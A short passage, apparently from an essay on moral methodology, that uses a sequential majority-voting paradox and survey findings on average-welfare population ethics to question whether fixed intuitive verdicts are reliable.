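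Verdicts held fixed can exclude even a rule that people use, because people may not see all its consequences. Suppose three people rank four options as ABCD, DABC and BCDA, and decide by a series of majority votes. A beats B, D then beats A, and C beats D in the final vote. C wins, although all three people rank B above it. Legislatures that vote on amendments one after another can reach the same kind of result.

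Philosophers' sense of what is obvious is an unreliable guide to which verdicts belong in this group. Most philosophers reject ranking populations by average welfare, partly because this rule favours adding miserable people to a world whose inhabitants are even more miserable. But when Caviola and colleagues put such cases to the public, participants judged it better to add the suffering people, as long as this raised the average.
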